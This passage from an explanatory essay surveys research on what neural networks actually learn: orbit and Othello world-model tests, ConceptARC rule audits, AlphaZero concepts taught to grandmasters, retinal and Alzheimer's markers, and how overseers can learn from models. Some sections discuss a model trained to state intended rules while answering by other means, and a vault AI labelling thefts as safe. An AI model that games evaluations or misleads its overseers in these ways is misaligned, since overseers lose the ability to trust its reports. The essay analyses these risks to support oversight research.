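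A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested what a network relies on when it has to learn something new. In the corridor, the test would be to label each room 0 or 1 at random, train the network a little further on some labelled routes and see how it labels the rest. If it relies on rooms, it should give the same label to any two routes that end in the same room. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect), a network of the usual kind scored 0.48 in a five-room corridor. In Othello it scored 0.70, but a network with no experience of the game scored 0.71.

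This is consistent with the earlier Othello results, because a network can represent the board and use it to choose moves without relying on it to learn a different task. The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained to output the whole board often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. They had kept about as much information about the board as their original task required.

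The same study put this question to planetary motion. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to much else:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict forces, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. The search itself worked, because it recovered Newton's law every time from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

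Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them like words in a vocabulary, so the network began with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Liu's team used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise in training to stop errors from building up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of the forces.

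A network can therefore learn Newton's law from orbits, but Liu and colleagues already knew the law. They restricted the network to recent positions because, in Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the last two. Someone studying a system whose law is unknown would not know which restriction to try.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model may also solve a puzzle by a rule its designers didn't intend. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), using ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". They asked three models for both the answer and the rule behind it, then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other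 way, and those that were wrong.

The models received each grid as a table of numbers, and several of their rules depended on the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least common colours, sorting them by number and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer.

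| | Right answers | Right answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave with their correct answers. People also saw pictures, so they had no code numbers to exploit. As with any self-report, the rule a model states may not be the one it used, but the stated rules matched the models' answers in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

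When the models saw pictures too, their scores fell sharply, but the rules they stated held up better. o3 gave the right answer in only 29.2% of cases but stated the intended rule in 40.0%. Like the taxi network that lost its place on a good map, it often had the right idea but could not carry it out, so a low score can mislead as much as a high one.

All three models are now old, and nobody has repeated the sorting of rules on current ones. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) use a check that needs no stated rules. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same ideas, and gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of the original three. A rule that works only by accident should fail on some of the ten. The best of the freely downloadable models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than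 24% of the puzzles.

If success on one grid were independent of success on the others, a model with 63% accuracy would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The models must therefore have dependable rules for some puzzles and not for others. They did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid or about which objects are above others, and badly on counting and ordering. But failing one of a puzzle's ten grids does not prove that a model has the wrong rule. A solver with the right rule who makes a mistake on 5% of grids would complete only 60% of the puzzles.

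Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' activations. The puzzles grouped by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement, and much less by ideas like "inside and outside". The models had learned categories that hold across very different puzzles, but mostly not the ones people had designed the test around.

### When the test becomes the target

A test score is a proxy for understanding, so Goodhart's law applies to it. In 2024 a competition offered $600,000 for a program that could solve more than 85% of a private set of ARC puzzles, and the best entry reached about 54%. A pre-release version of o3 then scored 88% on a similar set, and leading models have since come close to the maximum on the original benchmark. But OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly trained o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC's public puzzles. That is a legitimate use of a training set, but it means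 a high score on those puzzles partly reflects practice. *PotARCin* reports a gap between scores on public and new puzzles, but it considers the new ones harder as well, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of practice.

Developers could also train a model for any of the other tests, for example on thousands of reworded problems or on exercises that pair a definition with its use. Some of this training would teach the ability itself, as practice does for people. The risk that a model learns to pass without gaining the ability is greatest in tests where people judge what it says about itself. If developers rewarded a model for stating the intended rule, they might get a human simulator that states the rule but finds its answers another way.

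Memorising answers does not help when a program generates fresh puzzles, though a model could still learn patterns in how the program makes them. That may be difficult, since two networks that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch on generated puzzles got only 18% and 7% of the test grids right.

The tests also work only if someone already has the street map, the law of gravity or the intended rule. In the ConceptARC study, a rule that fits every example in an unexpected way counts as unintended, however good it is. Mitchell's group accept that such reasoning can be valuable in science, for instance when a model finds patterns in protein sequences that people have missed.

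## Can people learn what a machine has discovered?

People can benefit from a model's discovery without learning it, by following the model's answers. If they want to judge those answers, someone has to teach them what the model has learned. Researchers have tried this in chess by showing grandmasters a machine's moves, and in medicine by turning a model's hidden cues into features a doctor can look for.

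### Finding an idea in a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of its internal representations correspond to human chess concepts. But a strong program may also use concepts that human players don't. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another network, which plays at grandmaster level, and found that its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers with only 50–65%.

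Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that AlphaZero has but people don't. They assumed that each idea corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a list of numbers v that works like the weights of a linear probe. The score v · z measures how strongly the idea is present in the activations z. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, but people can't label positions for an idea they don't have.

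The researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers saved the activations z⁺ along the chosen line of play and the activations z⁻ along a clearly worse one. If the chosen line works by bringing about some idea, the idea's score should be higher along that line. They therefore looked for the v that minimises

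|v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, so that v captures one compact idea instead of everything that differs between the two lines. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality points the other way. Here is an invented example with three activations:

| | Chosen line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 5, 2) | (1, 5, 1) |
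| Step 2 | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 2) |

Only the first activation is higher on the chosen line at both steps. If the score has to be at least 1 higher at each step, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). Without a minimum gap, a list of zeros would satisfy the formula. Schut and colleagues searched layers with 16,384 activations and compared each chosen line with several worse ones. Any other position where the same inequalities hold is a *prototype*, an example of the idea in use.

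### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many directions found this way are familiar ideas, or apply to only one position. To find out which could be taught, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of an idea's prototypes. They trained this student to match the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. Training on any of the stronger program's moves might help, so for comparison they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate directions.

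To judge novelty, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and worked out the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild v from each set of directions:

novelty = error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games

They kept an idea only if this was positive however many directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the ideas that had passed the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

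The score is only a rough guide to what people know, because an idea that players understand but rarely get to use would also look new. Schut and colleagues add that any new idea will sound like known ideas when it is described, because the description has to use existing words.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers tested the surviving ideas on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The researchers never told the players what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

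| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 |

(For the fourth player, 7 of 15 would be a rise of 9 points. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives a final score of 44%, which fits 7 of 16 and a rise of 6.)

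Together the players' score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a stated standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average would have a standard error of at least 0.3. That would make the average gain less than three times its standard error, rather than seven times.

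A bigger weakness is that the study describes no comparison group for the grandmasters. The experiment with the student program compared training on prototypes with training on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, or took both tests without a lesson. The players may therefore have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the result a proof of concept, though they think top players are less likely to be affected because they already look for moves that aren't obvious.

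In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. After the lesson, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles on this idea, up from none of four.

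Schut and colleagues describe the idea as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. That description would fit much good chess, and nobody could use it to find the bishop move. The researchers concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the idea, it was from examples that nobody could sum up, as apprentices learn a craft.

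### What gives away a patient's sex

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The network learned to tell a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of patients, although eye doctors had not known of any visible difference between male and female retinas. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.93 for another model, which correctly classified 78.6% of photographs from an outside hospital.

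Poplin and colleagues mapped the image areas that mattered most to the predictions. When the prediction was of a person's sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Such maps don't show which feature of the highlighted area matters. They also came from smaller, weaker networks than the one that made the accurate predictions, so they may not explain that network's predictions.

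Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), used such pictures only as a source of ideas to test:

1. They trained their own network to tell male from female retinas.
2. They studied maps of what influenced it, along with photographs that a program had altered to look more male or more female to the network. The "more male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these impressions the researchers wrote down 14 hypotheses about things they could measure, such as the number of branches in the blood vessels.
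3. They measured these things in 100 new photographs, and nine hypotheses held up.
4. They retested the nine on another 400 photographs, with a correction for testing several at once, and five held up.

The vessels in male eyes had more branches, more junctions and a greater total length, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. These differences were small. Male eyes averaged 351 branches and female eyes 335, with a standard deviation of about 60 in each group. Given one male and one female eye, someone who always guessed that the eye with more branches was male would be right about 58% of the time.

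The researchers then gave 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs a 15-minute lesson. It described the differences with illustrations, followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before and after the lesson, participants picked the male eye in 100 pairs. An AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, so it can stand beside their scores:

| Who judged | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
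|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People with no experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |
| Delavari and colleagues' network (two test sets) | – | 66% and 73% |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | – | 97% |

Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing, where finding the feature was also the hard part.

They also suggest that people may have learned everything the researchers had drawn out of their network, since people and network were about equally accurate, but this does not show that they used the same cues. The network had also learned from only 3,306 photographs, compared with about 1.8 million for Poplin and colleagues' network. The trained ophthalmologists beat guessing by 16 points, while Poplin and colleagues' network beat it by 47. The comparison is rough because the photographs were different,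 but about two-thirds of that network's advantage over guessing remains unexplained.

The list of five differences may not include everything that people learned. If the differences were independent, someone who measured them exactly and combined them perfectly would pick the male eye in about 65% of pairs. Participants reached 66%, even though branches, junctions and total length overlap heavily and nobody can measure them exactly by eye. They may have picked up further cues from the practice pairs without being able to name them, or the test pairs may have been easier than the 400 photographs. A group that read the descriptions but had no practice, like Biederman and Shiffrar's novices, would have helped to settle this.

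### A possible marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reported on Pleiades, a model from the biology company Prima Mente. Pleiades has 7 billion weights and was trained on human DNA and the chemical marks on it, called methylation. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the classifier was trained on data from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

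Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, so the researchers expected the model to rely on it. Probes showed that the model's activations represented both methylation and the length of each fragment. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, the researchers split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and traced each feature's influence on the classifier. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly related to fragment length, which suggested measuring fragment length.

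The researchers then built a much simpler classifier without Pleiades. They computed 2,478 measurements of fragment length, each for a particular stretch of DNA, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. The simple classifier is just a weighted sum of these. They built others from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from, and tested all of them on 25 people from a separate study:

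| What the simple classifier used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to establish that fragment length is the best marker. The final classifier did no better than guessing on Parkinson's disease (0.51), which is some evidence that it does not simply detect any brain disease. Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and nobody has yet tested a biological mechanism.

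It is also unclear how much of the model's ability the 11 measurements retain. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades detected early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success, but that figure covers two diseases and is a success rate, not an AUC.

Still, this result differs in kind from what the grandmasters learned. Any laboratory with blood samples from people with and without the disease can check, without Pleiades, whether fragment lengths differ between the two groups.

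### Inventing words

Unlike branches and fragment lengths, which already had names, AlphaZero's bishop idea has none. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and models have different concepts and so need new words. Some would name machine concepts that people want to learn, and others human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A good word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative. Such words might help where a model's categories do not match ours, a problem Christiano and colleagues called ontology identification.

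So far researchers have mostly taught new words to models. A language model begins by converting each word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that its layers then process. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes how to add an invented word to the vocabulary, freeze all the model's weights and train only the new word's embedding. Each training example has three parts:

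- a request, such as "How do I get promoted?", with an instruction that uses the new word;
- an answer that shows the concept, for instance a flattering one;
- an answer that does not.

Training adjusts the word's embedding until the word makes flattering answers more likely. Nothing else in the model changes, so the word must draw on distinctions the model could already make.

The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. For a word trained on incorrect answers, it described answers that lacked completeness, coherence or meaning. To check a definition, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions passed because they contained ordinary words that looked unrelated to the concept but had a similar effect on the model. The researchers call these words "machine-only synonyms".

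A definition can therefore work on the model even if a person learns nothing from it. The researchers could notice the odd cases because they had trained the words on concepts people already understood, such as flattery or the length of an answer. If a model defined AlphaZero's bishop idea, nobody could tell whether the definition was right by reading it. Researchers would have to test whether players who had read the definition solved more new puzzles than players who had not.

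### What an overseer can use

Teaching by example can pass on a skill that nobody can state, but it also passes on the teacher's mistakes. The grandmasters scored points for agreeing with AlphaZero, which was reasonable because AlphaZero's results show how strong it is at chess. But suppose the owner of Christiano's vault learned to recognise safe plans from examples that the vault's computer had labelled. If the computer labelled some thefts as safe, the owner would learn to approve of them, and would probably feel more confident than before.

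People can test a statement even if they distrust its source. Delavari and colleagues drew 14 hypotheses from their impressions of their network and kept the five that measurements supported. A grandmaster who has acquired a feel for AlphaZero's moves has no such list to test. A partial list is therefore more useful to an overseer than a feel learned from the system itself, even if the feel leads to more correct answers.

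The overseer also needs to know whether a statement describes the world or the model. Delavari and colleagues showed that male and female eyes differ in five ways, but this does not prove that their network uses those differences. One could test that by adding vessel branches to a photograph and seeing whether the network's prediction changes. Goodfire has evidence that fragment length drives the model's diagnosis, but not that fragment length reflects the disease. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs to know whether a feature reflects the disease, while someone trying to predict when the model will fail needs to know whether the model uses that feature.

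Both teams could test their claims about people because they had records of each patient's sex or diagnosis. The vault's owner has records only of thefts that somebody discovered.

Skill that hasn't been put into words, like that of Heimer Carlson or OpenAI's expert testers, can still help an overseer decide what to investigate. But the overseer has to learn it from cases that people have checked without relying on the system being judged.
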